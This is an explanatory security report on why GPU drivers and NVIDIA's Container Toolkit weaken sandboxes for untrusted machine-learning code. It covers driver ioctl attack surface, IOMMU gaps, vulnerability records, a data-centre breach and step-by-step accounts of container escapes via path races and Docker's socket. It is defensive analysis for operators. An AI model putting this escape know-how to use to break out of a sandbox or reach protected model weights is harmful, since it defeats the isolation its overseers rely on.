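# GPU drivers and container toolkits as the weak point of sandboxed machine-learning jobs

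## What does an isolated job need in order to use a GPU?

A sandbox is a restricted environment for running code that a machine's owner does not trust. It gives the code enough of the machine to do its work but keeps it from reaching other people's files or other programs' memory. Web-hosting companies, for instance, sandbox their customers' programs. AI agents that write and run code, often without supervision, are a newer source of untrusted code. *GKE Sandbox*, Google Cloud's guide to sandboxing on its service, includes them among its examples of risky workloads.

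Most machine-learning jobs also need a graphics processing unit (GPU), a processor that does many simple calculations at once. A GPU is a separate device with its own memory, and programs reach it through a driver, the software that operates a device for the operating system. Part of the GPU driver has full control of the host, the physical machine that runs the job, and a sandboxed job that uses a GPU can send requests to that part. How much harm those requests can do depends largely on the kind of sandbox.

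### Containers and virtual machines

The kernel is the core of an operating system. It runs with full privileges, manages memory and devices, and carries out system calls, which are requests from ordinary programs to do things such as open a file or get more memory.

A container is a group of processes with a restricted view of the host. The Linux kernel supplies the restrictions, and *Goldilocks Isolation* (2025), a paper on stronger container isolation, lists the main ones. Namespaces limit which files, processes and network connections the group can see. Control groups, or cgroups, cap the processor time and memory it can use. A seccomp filter limits the system calls it can make. Capabilities split up the administrator account's powers so that a process can have a few without the rest.

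All of these are rules inside one kernel, which the host and every container on it share, so they don't protect against a bug in how that kernel handles a permitted call. *Goldilocks Isolation* found that container escapes, in which an attacker gets out of a container and into the kernel or other containers, usually include a kernel exploit. The developers of gVisor, an open-source sandbox that handles a program's system calls in a kernel-like program of its own, write that a workload behind Linux's built-in restrictions is "only one system call away from host compromise".

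A virtual machine runs a complete operating system with its own kernel, called the guest kernel. Software called a hypervisor divides the physical machine among virtual machines, with help from processor features. Programs inside a virtual machine make their system calls to the guest kernel. An attacker who takes over that kernel still has to get past the hypervisor, which handles only certain events from the virtual machine. gVisor's developers, who take a competing approach, call virtual machines "the gold standard of workload isolation".

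The drawback of lightweight virtual machines is their overhead. On Google Cloud, each one uses a quarter of a processor core and 130 MiB of memory per group of containers, and takes one to two seconds to start, compared with under 200 milliseconds for gVisor. This overhead would be tolerable for a training job that runs for days. But Google Cloud does not support GPUs in its lightweight virtual machines, so a sandboxed GPU job there has to use gVisor, which relies on the GPU driver in the host kernel.

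### One small program from start to result

Take a program that multiplies a million numbers by two on an NVIDIA GPU. Its author writes it in CUDA, NVIDIA's programming platform, and the source code has four main steps: reserve some GPU memory, copy the numbers into it, run a function on the GPU, and copy the result back. (CUDA programmers call such a function a "kernel". It has nothing to do with the operating-system kernel, and "GPU function" avoids the clash.)

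NVIDIA's driver has two parts. The user-mode driver is a set of libraries that load into the program's process and have no more privilege than the program. The kernel-mode driver runs inside the operating-system kernel, with full privileges. *Revealing NVIDIA Closed-Source Driver Command Streams for CPU-GPU Runtime Behavior Insight* (Yan, Karlin and Grant, 2026) describes how the user-mode driver handles most requests itself and forwards only those that need operating-system privileges, such as mapping memory, to the kernel-mode driver. NVIDIA opened the kernel-mode driver's source in 2022 but keeps the user-mode driver's source closed.

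Both parts must come from the same release, according to gVisor's *Nvidia Driver Proxy* (2023), the design document for that sandbox's GPU support. A container image built on another machine may hold the wrong release. The usual remedy is to add the host's copy of the libraries when the container starts, which NVIDIA's Container Toolkit does from the host.

The toolkit also adds device files, which look like ordinary files but connect a program to a driver. Our program needs `/dev/nvidiactl` for general control, a numbered file for each GPU it uses (`/dev/nvidia0` for the first), and `/dev/nvidia-uvm` for memory that the processor and GPU share.

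The user-mode driver opens these files and makes ioctl calls on them. An ioctl is a system call that sends a driver a numbered command with a block of parameters, and each driver defines its own commands. In our program, the first calls create objects inside the kernel-mode driver, including a GPU address space and a channel for submitting work. The driver returns a number called a handle for each object, and later calls use the handle to refer to the object. By default, the driver rejects a handle that belongs to a different opening of the control file, which stops one program from using another's objects.

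Even a trivial GPU program makes many kinds of request to the driver. gVisor's developers recorded a minimal CUDA job and listed fourteen ioctl commands for the main driver module and ten for the shared-memory module. One of the fourteen carries a second layer of commands, of which the job used more than forty, plus nine that the developers could not find in the published source. A seccomp filter can distinguish the fourteen from one another, but it cannot read parameters that a program passes through memory, so it cannot tell the second-layer commands apart.

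Next, the program requests GPU memory, and the kernel-mode driver allocates it and fills in the GPU's page tables, which translate a program's addresses into physical locations. According to *GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026), a memory management unit on the GPU enforces these tables to keep programs apart, and code running on the GPU can reach only the addresses that the driver has set up for it.

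The program also needs some GPU memory and control registers to appear in its own CPU address space. It first opens a new handle to a device file. Then it makes an ioctl call on the control file it already has open, which attaches a description of the wanted memory to the new handle. Finally, it calls `mmap`, the system call that maps a file or device into a process's memory, on the new handle. After that, writes to certain addresses in the program's memory go straight to the GPU.

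Copying in the numbers doesn't require another call into the kernel. The user-mode driver writes the copy command into a command buffer, adds an entry with the buffer's address and length to a queue, and then writes the channel's number to a register known as the doorbell. The GPU then fetches and executes the command. To observe this, Yan and colleagues had to modify the kernel-mode driver so that it set a hardware watchpoint on the doorbell's address, which paused the program at each write while they read the buffer. In one trace, a command to copy 64 MB took only fifteen entries of four bytes each. With CUDA 13.0, one doorbell write was enough to launch a chain of 2,000 GPU functions.

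A sandbox that inspects system calls can check how a job sets itself up, but the work the job then gives the GPU bypasses this inspection. Other programs' data on the GPU is then safe only if the driver built the page tables correctly and the hardware enforces them.

The numbers themselves travel by direct memory access (DMA), in which a device reads or writes main memory without the processor copying each byte. On Yan and colleagues' machine, the driver packed transfers below 24 KiB into the command buffer and used a dedicated copy engine on the GPU for larger ones. A million numbers take up about 4 MB, so the copy engine would move them. CUDA programs commonly keep such data in pinned memory, pages that the operating system holds in place while the GPU uses them.

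The multiplication and the copy back go through the same queue and doorbell. After the last command, the user-mode driver adds one that makes the GPU write an agreed value to an agreed address. The GPU runs the commands in order, so once that value appears, the result is ready and the program reads it from main memory.

### What the IOMMU limits

A device with direct memory access (DMA) reads and writes main memory by itself, so an unrestricted device could read or overwrite the kernel. The Linux kernel documentation's *VFIO* page calls this the greatest risk a device poses to system integrity. The input/output memory management unit (IOMMU) is the hardware that limits this access. It translates the address in each DMA request into a physical address, using tables that system software maintains (Song, Cao and colleagues, 2026, *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared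 Host Memory Subsystem*). If the tables hold no entry for a page, the device cannot reach it.

The IOMMU protects main memory from the GPU, but it doesn't protect the GPU's own memory, where another job's model might sit. Only the GPU's page tables guard that. The IOMMU also has to let the GPU write to the parts of main memory it uses to exchange data with the driver, so those parts remain exposed.

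Lin and colleagues exploited this. Starting from an ordinary CUDA program, they gained control of a GPU's memory by inducing errors in its memory chips. They then used the GPU to corrupt driver data that it had permission to write, which gave them an administrator's command line on the host even though the IOMMU was on. Their target was a workstation card, the RTX A6000, with error correction off, and nobody had shown the same memory errors on the server GPUs that use a different type of memory. However, the last step does not depend on the type of memory, because it worked through the kernel-mode driver's reliance on data that the GPU could alter.

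Whether the IOMMU can isolate a device also depends on how the device is connected. According to the Linux kernel documentation, some devices behind a shared bridge can exchange data without the traffic reaching the IOMMU. Linux therefore sorts devices into groups, which may contain several devices, and treats the group as the smallest unit it can isolate.

Operators of machines with many GPUs have a reason to weaken this protection. GPUs in a large training job send each other data directly, and the IOMMU can force that traffic through the processor, which slows it badly or even hangs the job. NVIDIA's *GPU troubleshooting*, a guide for its GPU communication library, advises operators who don't use virtual machines, which need Access Control Services on, to turn that feature off in the switches that connect the GPUs. On some systems, this requires disabling I/O virtualisation in the machine's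 startup settings, which also disables the IOMMU. So a machine tuned for fast training may have GPUs that nothing confines, and its operator would have to check.

### Two meanings of "passthrough"

The small program used the kernel-mode driver in the host's own kernel. Ordinary containers all get their GPUs this way, which can be called "host-driver access". They do so even when operators divide the hardware. *PAGE404* (2026), a paper on attacks against GPU isolation, considers tenants who each have their own container and GPU hardware partition, and notes that the containers still share one driver, `nvidia.ko`.

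Passthrough, in the strict sense, means assigning a whole physical GPU to a virtual machine. The host's driver releases the device, and the guest kernel loads its own kernel-mode driver. Malicious code that compromises this driver takes over the guest kernel, but it still has to get past the hypervisor and the IOMMU. Docker's *Enable NVIDIA GPU passthrough* uses the word in this sense for an experimental feature that assigns the GPU to a virtual machine using VFIO, a Linux framework for device assignment. The host must have its IOMMU enabled, and NVIDIA's kernel modules load inside the guest. Google's rented machines mostly work the same way. Google Cloud's *About GPU instances* describes a "pass-through mode" that gives each instance direct control over its GPUs and their memory.

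People also use "passthrough" for host-driver access, and gVisor's own documents use the word in both senses. *TPU Support*, a guide to using Google's own AI chips inside the gVisor sandbox, calls gVisor's proxy "a passthrough driver" and means that it passes each ioctl call through to the driver on the host. The design document for gVisor's NVIDIA support uses "passthrough mode" in the strict sense in a passage on Google's virtual machines.

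NVIDIA's description of OpenShell, its sandbox for AI agents, is even harder to interpret. NVIDIA writes in its promotional material that "GPU passthrough exposes the GPU device inside the sandbox container". According to NVIDIA's documentation page *Manage Sandboxes*, sandboxes that run on Docker receive the device through the Container Device Interface (CDI), a standard file that lists what to add to a container so that it can use a device. This is host-driver access, but NVIDIA also offers OpenShell sandboxes that are virtual machines, including ones with a GPU. The option that requests the GPU is `--gpu` for both kinds of sandbox, and Docker uses the same name for its strict passthrough option.

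The word "isolated" is best reserved for virtual machines. Anyone evaluating a product advertised as isolated needs to know whether the NVIDIA driver runs in the host's kernel or a virtual machine's.

### What the job newly depends on

A job that uses only the CPU relies mainly on a kernel or a hypervisor for isolation. Using a GPU requires four more things to work.

An isolated job needs software to set up its container. The Container Toolkit does this on the host before the job starts, acting on a request for GPUs in the container's specification. A mistake during setup can expose the host before the job makes its first ioctl call.

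An isolated job also needs a kernel-mode driver. With host-driver access, every job on the machine shares the host's driver, and a successful attack on it gives the attacker full control of the host. Passthrough moves the driver into a guest, so an attacker who compromises it gains control of that guest rather than the host.

The driver depends on the GPU's firmware and hardware. NVIDIA's recent GPUs contain a small processor, the GPU System Processor (GSP), whose firmware starts the GPU and manages its resources. Lin and colleagues count the GSP among the privileged parts of the system, along with the memory management unit that enforces the page tables. Both are on the physical card, so a job in a virtual machine depends on them as much as a job in a container does.

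Finally, an isolated job depends on whoever else uses its GPU, whether at the same time or before or after it. Giving each job a separate GPU removes most of this problem but not all of it, because the GPUs can still share other hardware. Song and colleagues put two tenants on separate GPUs, with separate IOMMU hardware, and had one of them time reads from its own pinned memory. The reads slowed when the other GPU was writing to main memory, because both shared a memory controller. The first tenant could use these delays to estimate the length of answers from the second tenant's language model, with a rank correlation of 0.99. The attack needs a model that writes to main memory steadily, and a production serving system with bursty traffic did not leak measurably. The length of an answer also doesn't reveal any of the model's weights.

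### An eight-GPU machine with protected weights

Suppose a laboratory owns a machine with eight GPUs. A researcher submits a job containing code that nobody has reviewed, perhaps a package from the internet or a program written by an AI agent, and the scheduler gives the job one GPU. The same machine holds the weights of a valuable model, which must not leak. Weights are the numbers produced by training, and anyone who wants to run a copy of the model needs them. In one version of the example, the weights are files on the machine's disk that the job has no permission to read. In the other, another job on the machine has loaded them into GPU memory and is using them to answer queries.

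The researcher may be honest, and the attacker is whoever wrote the malicious part of the code. The attacker can already run any CUDA program on the assigned GPU, because a sandbox is meant to allow that.

The host is the most valuable target for an attacker. Code with full control of the host's kernel can read the disk, and it can also read GPU memory because it has the same powers as the kernel-mode driver. An attacker with this control could therefore leak the data in both versions of the example.

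A more modest goal is to read another job's memory. An attacker who gets past only the GPU's page tables can copy the weights from another job on the same GPU. Files on disk stay safe from this attack unless a job loads them into GPU memory.

The attacker may also try to leave something behind for the next job, such as an altered file on the host or a change to the GPU that persists after the job ends. This suits a patient attacker and a machine that runs one job at a time. If the untrusted job uses the GPU on Monday and the laboratory loads its weights there on Tuesday, the weights are safe only if nothing from Monday's job remains.

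## Why is a GPU driver dangerous to expose to untrusted code?

A GPU job needs the driver to run, so a sandbox can't block access to it the way it can often block access to the network or other people's files. If the laboratory's unreviewed code runs in an ordinary container, the weights are only as safe as the driver's handling of hostile requests. The driver accepts many kinds of requests, and researchers keep finding mistakes in how it handles them.

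### Inside the kernel-mode driver

NVIDIA's kernel-mode driver for Linux is a set of kernel modules, pieces of code that the kernel can load while it runs. A CUDA job uses two of them. `nvidia.ko` handles calls on the control file and the numbered GPU files, and `nvidia-uvm.ko` handles calls on the file for memory that the CPU and GPU share.

gVisor's developers followed the path of a request through the published source code. The main module handles a few commands as soon as they arrive. It hands most of them to a subsystem called the resource manager, which creates channels, allocates memory and reports on the hardware.

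The resource manager tracks what a program has on the GPU as a tree of objects. For the small program that doubled a million numbers, the root of the tree represents the program as a client of the driver. Below it is an object for the GPU, and further down are objects for the address space, the channel, the compute engine and the copy engine. One ioctl command, the allocation command, creates most of these objects. The program passes it a class number, which determines what parameters the driver expects and what code reads them. The minimal CUDA job that gVisor's developers recorded used thirteen classes, so this one command amounted to thirteen different requests.

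The control command, which carries the second layer of commands, varies even more. Its parameters include an object's handle, the number of a second-layer command, and a pointer to that command's parameters. Most of the second-layer commands that gVisor's developers could name only retrieve information, such as the GPU's name or whether error correction is on. Others make changes, such as attaching a GPU or turning off a watchdog timer.

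The minimal job sent 78 different commands to the two modules, counting the second layer. That count comes from one program on one machine in 2023, so larger jobs may well need more. An attacker can also try commands that no normal job uses.

The shared-memory module can also run without a system call from the job. CUDA lets a program reserve memory that both the processor and the GPU can use, and the module moves each page to whichever of them needs it. When GPU code touches a page in main memory, the GPU raises a page fault and the module moves the page. A job can therefore make kernel code run just by having the GPU read an address, and gVisor's sandbox cannot intercept these faults directly. A CUDA job can reach the module even though machine-learning programs may seldom need this feature. gVisor's developers found only one use of it in PyTorch, a popular machine-learning library, outside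 the library's tests.

The driver must also track memory that belongs to the job. A program can give the driver the address of some of its memory and ask for an object that represents it. The driver has the kernel pin those pages and keeps them pinned until the object is destroyed. If it unpinned them too early, the GPU might still have access to pages that the kernel had since given to another program.

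### How a bug becomes control of the host

NVIDIA's libraries normally fill in the parameters of these requests. But the libraries run inside the job's process, so malicious code can bypass them and make ioctl calls with any values. The kernel-mode driver therefore cannot trust any size, address or handle it receives.

When it fails to, the mistakes are of familiar kinds. Security NEXT's *NVIDIA製GPU関連ソフトに脆弱性* (2026), a Japanese news report on NVIDIA's security bulletin of 30 September 2026, lists several.

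In an out-of-bounds access, the driver reads or writes past the end of a block of memory, often because it used a number from the program without checking it properly. The vulnerability database GCVE (2025) lists an example, CVE-2025-23278 (a CVE number is a public identifier for one vulnerability). The driver did not properly check an index, which an attacker could supply "by issuing a call with crafted parameters".

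In a use-after-free bug, the driver frees an object but keeps a pointer to it, and the kernel reuses that memory for something else, perhaps something the attacker controls. Programmers have many chances to make this mistake when they manage a tree of objects that refer to one another. The worst flaw in NVIDIA's May 2026 batch, CVE-2026-24187, was a use-after-free with a severity score of 8.8 out of 10, according to TechRadar's *Nvidia tells users to update GPU drivers now or face possible attack*.

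With so many classes of object, the driver is at risk of type confusion, in which it handles an object of one class as if it belonged to another. Access-control flaws can occur without any memory error, when the driver carries out a valid command for a program that had no right to give it. CVE-2026-24190 appears to be an access-control flaw; secualive.jp's *CVE 2026 24190* (2026) describes a flaw in the kernel-mode layer that could give a user improper access to GPU resources.

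Memory errors do far more damage in the kernel than in an ordinary program. The kernel's memory holds the records of which user each process belongs to and which namespaces confine it. An attacker who can write to chosen places in that memory can edit those records to give the job administrator privileges outside its container. A flaw that only allows reading is less powerful, but it may expose other programs' data or reveal addresses that the attacker needs to exploit a second flaw.

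Turning a bug into a working attack still takes skill, and a clumsy attempt is likely to crash the machine. NVIDIA's bulletins describe what an attacker might achieve, so a listed flaw does not prove that a working exploit exists.

### "Proprietary" describes only part of the driver

The source code for the kernel modules, the most dangerous part of NVIDIA's driver to expose, is public, so the driver's reputation as proprietary software is only partly deserved. A closed version of the modules also exists, but Google switched its container operating system to the open one with driver release 525.

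| Part | Where it runs | Source code | What an attacker gains by controlling it |
|---|---|---|---|
| User-mode driver, including the CUDA libraries | In the job's own process | Closed | Nothing that the job didn't already have |
| Kernel modules | In the kernel of the host, or of a guest with its own GPU | Published | Full control of that kernel |
| GSP firmware | On the GPU | Closed | Control over the GPU's resources |

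The published source makes the driver much easier to audit. gVisor's developers could read how the driver checks handles and plan to copy the definitions of each command's parameters, which their own software needed. With closed modules, they would have had to infer all this from the driver's behaviour or machine code.

Malicious code can bypass the closed libraries, so they matter less to the host's safety than one might expect. But they make it harder to work out which commands a normal job needs, so gVisor's developers had to run programs and record the calls. The developers could only guess whether the nine commands missing from the published source belonged to the closed version of the modules or were "just well-hidden".

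The firmware is the more serious gap. On recent GPUs, the GSP does part of the resource manager's work, so an audit of the published code covers only the host's side of it. Some of the flaws in the September 2026 bulletin were in firmware. A compromised GSP might also give an attacker a way into the host, since Lin and colleagues took over a machine by corrupting driver data that the GPU had permission to write. But they did not attack the GSP's firmware, so this remains an inference.

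Audits also go out of date. NVIDIA does not guarantee that the interface between the modules and the libraries will stay the same between releases, so auditors have to review the changes in each new one.

Attackers can read the published source too, and they can compare a patched release with the one before it. NVIDIA's bulletins usually describe a flaw in one or two vague sentences, but the changed lines of code may show where the mistake was. Keeping the source closed would slow attackers down but not stop them, because people also compare compiled programs. On balance, publishing the source probably helps defenders who update quickly and hurts those who don't.

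### The vulnerability record

NVIDIA discloses driver flaws in batches, which came every three or four months when gVisor's developers looked in 2023. The batch of 30 September 2026 was exceptionally large, with 114 CVEs. Security NEXT reports that 98 of these, 63 rated high severity and 35 medium, were in what NVIDIA calls the display driver, which compute jobs also use. The other 16 were in vGPU software, which divides one GPU among several virtual machines. HardverFokusz.hu's *Kritikus Nvidia-frissítés érkezett régebbi GPU-khoz* (2026) identifies one of those 16, CVE-2026-47574, as the only critical flaw in the batch, with a score of 9.9.

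Earlier batches were much smaller:

- **October 2024.** TweakTown's *NVIDIA confirms eight high-risk vulnerabilities in GeForce drivers, urges everyone updates* counts at least eight high-risk flaws, apparently in the update that Cyber Security News dates to 22 October.
- **October 2025.** heise's *Malicious code gaps in Nvidia GPU drivers closed* covers a batch of nine flaws, five of them rated high.
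- **May 2026.** TechRadar counts 14 flaws, while Cybersecurity Help's *SB2026051922* (2026) counts 15.

These figures are for single batches, not yearly totals, and the outlets may count differently, but neither problem could explain a jump from about 15 to 114. Published flaws have also increased across NVIDIA's other products. The site stack.watch, which tallies CVEs by company, lists 34 for NVIDIA in 2024, 174 in 2025 and 418 in 2026 by mid-November.

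The 98 driver flaws cover Windows as well as Linux, so fewer probably affect a Linux GPU server. Cybersecurity Help's *SB2025101448* (2025) lists six Linux driver flaws from the October 2025 batch, all of which require local access, meaning the attacker must already be able to run code on the machine.

The count may be rising because people have become better at finding flaws, not because the driver is getting worse. Most of these flaws may have been in the code for years. Two likely tools are fuzzing, in which a program sends the driver random or malformed requests, and AI systems that read source code. NVIDIA's record doesn't show how much either contributed, and its acknowledgements page credits outside researchers with the CVEs they reported without listing their methods. Whatever the cause, 98 flaws in one batch suggest that many more remain, so an operator who has installed every patch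 should still assume that the driver contains exploitable bugs.

### Would these flaws help a confined job?

However, many of these flaws only cause crashes, including half the Linux flaws in October 2025. NVIDIA's *Security Bulletin* (2025) describes three null pointer dereferences, in which the driver tries to use a pointer with no valid address, and lists denial of service as the only possible result. A user could trigger one of them just by allocating a particular memory resource, which suggests that a confined job could too. On the laboratory's machine, a crash could stop the jobs on all eight GPUs, but it would not leak the weights.

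The other three were more serious. One was an out-of-bounds read in the video decoder that could disclose information. Another was a race condition, a mistake that depends on the timing of two operations, and an attacker might use it to run code with higher privileges. The UAE Cyber Security Council's list for that month also includes a use-after-free with a score of 7.0.

The same reply looks weaker for September 2026. In version 3.1 of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a flaw that only lets an ordinary local user crash the machine normally scores 5.5, which is medium, and high ratings start at 7.0. Most of the 63 high-rated driver flaws must therefore allow more than a crash, such as exposing secret data or giving an attacker control of the machine.

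Some flaws also need access that a confined job doesn't have. Cybersecurity Help's list for May 2026 includes a race condition in the Linux driver, CVE-2026-24198, that only a privileged local user can exploit. A container that withholds administrator privileges should prevent this. A sandbox for compute jobs could also deny access to video decoding, which would have blocked the out-of-bounds read from October 2025.

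According to the secualive.jp entry for CVE-2026-24190, an attacker needs only low privileges, no help from another user and no unusual conditions, and the possible results include running code and gaining privileges. The entry does not identify the vulnerable command, so an operator cannot tell from it whether a particular sandbox would have refused the request. In 2023, gVisor's developers wanted to know how many published driver flaws they could block by filtering parameters, but concluded that NVIDIA released too little information to tell.

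Both replies are therefore right about some flaws, but the bulletins don't give enough information to tell how many a sandboxed job could still exploit. A single flaw that gave the job control of the kernel would be enough for it to escape the sandbox.

A flaw that requires "local access" is often minor on a machine that runs only trusted software, but on a shared machine it can be more serious than the phrase suggests. Cybersecurity Help gave every flaw in the May 2026 batch its lowest severity rating, presumably because attackers need local access to exploit them. OSG (2026), an organisation that supports shared computing for research, rated the same batch high and judged the Linux driver flaws the most relevant part of it. Its members run jobs for many different users, so an attacker may already have an account.

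In *NVIDIA GPU Display Driver Security Bulletin (CVE-2026-24187)*, on NVIDIA's developer forum, a customer with GPU servers on a closed network asked whether patching was mandatory when the flaw was local and the machines had no outside connection. The answer should depend on what the machines run. A closed network makes it harder to send stolen weights out, but it does not protect the driver from a malicious package that somebody carries in and runs as a GPU job. An attacker in a sandboxed job starts with local access, because the operator has agreed to run the attacker's code.

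Until late 2026, there was little public evidence of attackers using these flaws. When heise reported on the October 2025 batch, it knew of no attacks. The US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no exploitation of CVE-2025-23277, another out-of-bounds flaw in the kernel-mode driver, according to its assessment in the GCVE entry.

### The breach at NHN Cloud

On 6 December 2026, the South Korean company NHN Cloud announced that an attacker had exploited a flaw in an NVIDIA GPU driver to break into its data centre in Gwangju, the country's National AI Data Center. The centre runs AI workloads for about 200 institutions and commercial clients, according to *Hackers Breach South Korea's National AI Data Center* (Faisal, 2026).

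The first attempt came at about 5:25 a.m. on 29 November, a week before the announcement. Lee Jun-young's *NHN클라우드 광주 데이터센터 해킹* (2026), an article in the Korean newspaper Herald Business, reports that the attacker used the driver flaw to get into a container inside the data centre. During its investigation, the company also found malware on hypervisors. Records showed that some of the customer machines on those hypervisors had communicated with outside servers.

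NHN Cloud blocked two outside addresses, isolated the machines the attacker had used to reach other systems, and revoked credentials that might have leaked. It also shut off the programming interface of an operations-management tool after confirming that the attacker had compromised it, according to Eastmoney's *英伟达GPU驱动漏洞成突破口* (2026), a Chinese news report. The company notified the Korea Internet & Security Agency, began contacting affected customers, and asked them to check their logs for the two addresses.

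As of 7 December, NHN Cloud had not published the CVE number or the driver version, so other operators couldn't tell whether NVIDIA had already patched the flaw. The company also had not disclosed how many customers were affected, who the attacker was or how the attacker got from the container to the hypervisors.

Even the first step in NHN Cloud's account is puzzling, because it has a driver flaw letting the attacker in. Only code already running on the machine can call the driver, so an attacker normally uses a driver flaw to get out of a container. The attacker may have already been running code in one container and used the driver to reach another. Or the company may be using "driver" loosely for other NVIDIA software, such as the Container Toolkit, which has also had serious flaws. The public account does not confirm either explanation.

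The second step could have happened in at least two ways. The attacker may have used the driver flaw to take over a host's kernel and reached the hypervisor from there. Or the attacker may have found credentials in the container and used them to log in to the hypervisors, perhaps through the compromised management tool. In that case, the driver flaw provided only initial access, and poor separation of the company's internal systems let the attacker reach the hypervisors. Eastmoney's report concludes that a driver flaw can spread to the container layer that is meant to separate customers. That is plausible, but the published facts don't establish it.

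If NHN Cloud's account is correct, the breach still shows that the danger from driver flaws is more than theoretical. It is weaker evidence about virtual machines, because nobody has shown that the attacker broke out of one, and the compromised container may have belonged to the company's own infrastructure.

The harm to customers is also uncertain. Faisal reports that NHN Cloud said the content of services on the affected customer servers had been exposed, while Eastmoney describes it as at risk of exposure. The company has confirmed no leak of personal information, but model weights are not personal information, so this is little reassurance to a customer who kept weights on one of those servers.

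## How did flaws in NVIDIA's Container Toolkit let containers reach the host?

The Container Toolkit runs before the job starts, so a flaw in it can give an attacker access to the host without an attack on the driver. NVIDIA disclosed at least ten toolkit flaws between September 2024 and July 2026. Three of the most serious involved the same feature, which lets a container supply its own CUDA libraries.

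### What happens when a GPU container starts

A container starts from an image, a package that holds a complete file tree and instructions such as which program to run. The image also sets environment variables, named settings that a program receives when it starts. Whoever builds the image chooses all of this.

Several programs turn an image into a running container. Wiz, a cloud-security company whose researchers found the best-known toolkit flaws, describes how this works with Docker, a popular tool for running containers. Docker turns the user's request into a container definition, which covers the container's resources and settings. Another program, containerd, then takes over managing the container and calls a third, runc, to create it.

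The toolkit inserts itself into this chain. Its installation changes Docker's settings so that Docker calls NVIDIA's own runtime program, which then calls runc. Until version 1.18, the toolkit by default used what NVIDIA now calls legacy mode, in which a container starts like this:

1. NVIDIA's runtime adds a hook to the container definition and passes the definition to runc. A hook is a program that the runtime calls at a set moment in a container's life.
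2. runc begins to create the container and then calls the hook.
3. The hook, which runs on the host with administrator privileges, mounts the GPU's device files and NVIDIA's libraries into the container's file tree. Mounting makes a file or directory appear at another path without copying it.
4. runc takes over again, applies the remaining restrictions and starts the job's program.

The third step is the risky one. The hook needs the host's privileges because it adds things that the container could not reach itself, but it works on a file tree that came from the image, before some of the container's restrictions apply. If the image can make the hook use the wrong path, the hook acts on that path with full access to the host.

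### A path that changes after the check

Most of the files that the hook mounts come from the host, so the image doesn't determine what they are. The exception is NVIDIA's compatibility libraries, which are newer copies of the user-mode driver that can work with an older kernel-mode driver, even though the two must usually match. An image can include these libraries, and the toolkit used to look for them there and mount them at the path where programs normally look for libraries. The source and destination of that mount were both inside a file tree that an attacker could design.

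The main danger in such a tree is symbolic links, entries that redirect to another path. A link in the image might point outside the container, and a host process that followed it would reach the host's files. To guard against this, the toolkit first listed the libraries and resolved every path, following any links, so that each result lay within the container. It then mounted the listed libraries one at a time.

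CVE-2024-0132 was a "time-of-check to time-of-use" flaw in the gap between those two steps. In this type of flaw, a program checks something, the thing changes, and the program uses it as if the check still held. Here, the toolkit itself made the change. A mount can replace what is visible at a path, and Wiz's researchers built an image in which mounting the first item on the list changed where the second path led. When the toolkit checked the second path, it led to an ordinary file inside the container. By the time the toolkit mounted it, the path led to the top of the host's file tree, so all the host's files appeared in the container.

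Many flaws of this type are race conditions, and an attacker may need many attempts to get the timing right. In Wiz's attack, the image determined the order of events in advance, so the attack did not depend on lucky timing.

### Why read-only access was enough

The host's files appeared in the container as read-only. Read-only access alone would let an attacker steal the laboratory's weights if they were stored as files on the machine's disk, but it would not let the attacker change the host or read weights from another job's GPU memory.

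Wiz completed the escape to the host through a Unix socket, a connection point for programs on the same machine. A socket has a path, as a file does, but a program that opens it connects to another program instead of reading stored data. A read-only mount prevents changes to files, but a program can still connect to a socket there and send messages.

Docker receives its commands through such a socket, including commands to start a new container with full privileges. Trend Micro's *Incomplete NVIDIA Patch to CVE-2024-0132 Exposes AI Infrastructure and Data* reports that Docker's security team regards this interface as privileged, so anyone who can use it effectively has administrator rights on the host. Wiz's researchers connected to the socket from inside their container and had Docker start a privileged one. They could then change any file on the host, monitor network traffic and inspect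 running processes. An attacker with that much control could also reach the weights in GPU memory.

### Two attempts at a fix

Wiz reported the flaw to NVIDIA on 1 September 2024, and NVIDIA released version 1.16.2 later that month. According to NVIDIA's *Release Notes*, this version skips directories and symbolic links when it mounts libraries. Wiz's attack relied on the toolkit accepting a directory in place of a file, so the change blocked the attack in its original form. But the toolkit still left a gap between checking a path and using it.

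Trend Micro, another security company, reviewed the patch in October 2024 and found that a specially built container could still reach the host's files. Wiz credits NVIDIA's security team with noticing that the patch was incomplete, so more than one group may have found the problem independently. Wiz withheld the technical details until NVIDIA had dealt with the problem.

The remaining flaw became public in February 2025 as CVE-2025-23359. GCVE (2025) lists its severity score as 8.3, compared with 9.0 for the original, and all versions up to 1.17.3 as affected. Operators who promptly installed the first patch had therefore remained vulnerable for months without knowing it.

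Version 1.17.4 stopped mounting the image's compatibility libraries by default. Operators can turn the old behaviour back on if their programs depend on it, but NVIDIA warns that this removes the protection. Trend Micro likewise lists 1.17.4 as vulnerable when the old behaviour is on.

As a workaround, NVIDIA also suggested setting an environment variable so that programs that need the newer libraries look for them where they already are in the image. This is safer because the program finds the libraries with its own limited privileges and no host process has to move anything. However, the same image may then fail on a host whose driver is newer than the image's libraries.

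Some administrators had to update NVIDIA's GPU Operator as well as the toolkit. Many install the toolkit through GPU Operator, which sets up GPU software on clusters that run Kubernetes, a system for managing containers across many machines. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *High Severity Vulnerability in NVIDIA Container Toolkit* (2024) lists GPU Operator versions up to 24.6.1 as affected by the original flaw. Because the first fix was incomplete, these administrators also had to update twice.

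During its review, Trend Micro also found a way to disable a host. When containers used a certain kind of shared mount, Linux kept some entries in its mount table after the containers ended. The table could grow until Docker could not start new containers and administrators could not log in remotely. Trend Micro could not determine whether Docker or the Linux kernel was at fault.

### Why gVisor didn't prevent it

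gVisor handles a sandboxed program's system calls itself, so one might expect it to stop an escape like this. But the attack did not use the sandboxed program's system calls. The toolkit's privileged process ran on the host, outside the sandbox, and mounted the host's files before the program started. After that, gVisor treated those files as part of the container. Wiz confirmed that the flaw affected gVisor, and gVisor's security team reviewed Wiz's account before publication.

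gVisor did make the second step harder. On some Linux distributions, Wiz's method of taking over the host through Docker's socket did not work without changes. This would be little comfort to the laboratory if its weights were on disk, because the first step already exposes them.

Any assessment of a GPU sandbox therefore has to include the setup software. Even if an operator chooses gVisor because it greatly reduces a job's access to the host's kernel, an attacker could still take over the host through a helper program that gVisor doesn't control.

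### The hook that inherited the image's settings

Version 1.17.5 restored support for compatibility libraries through a separate hook called `enable-cuda-compat`. The new hook avoided the earlier mistake but had a different one. Wiz revealed the flaw to NVIDIA on 17 May 2025 at Pwn2Own Berlin, a hacking contest, and NVIDIA published it on 15 July as CVE-2025-23266, with a severity score of 9.0.

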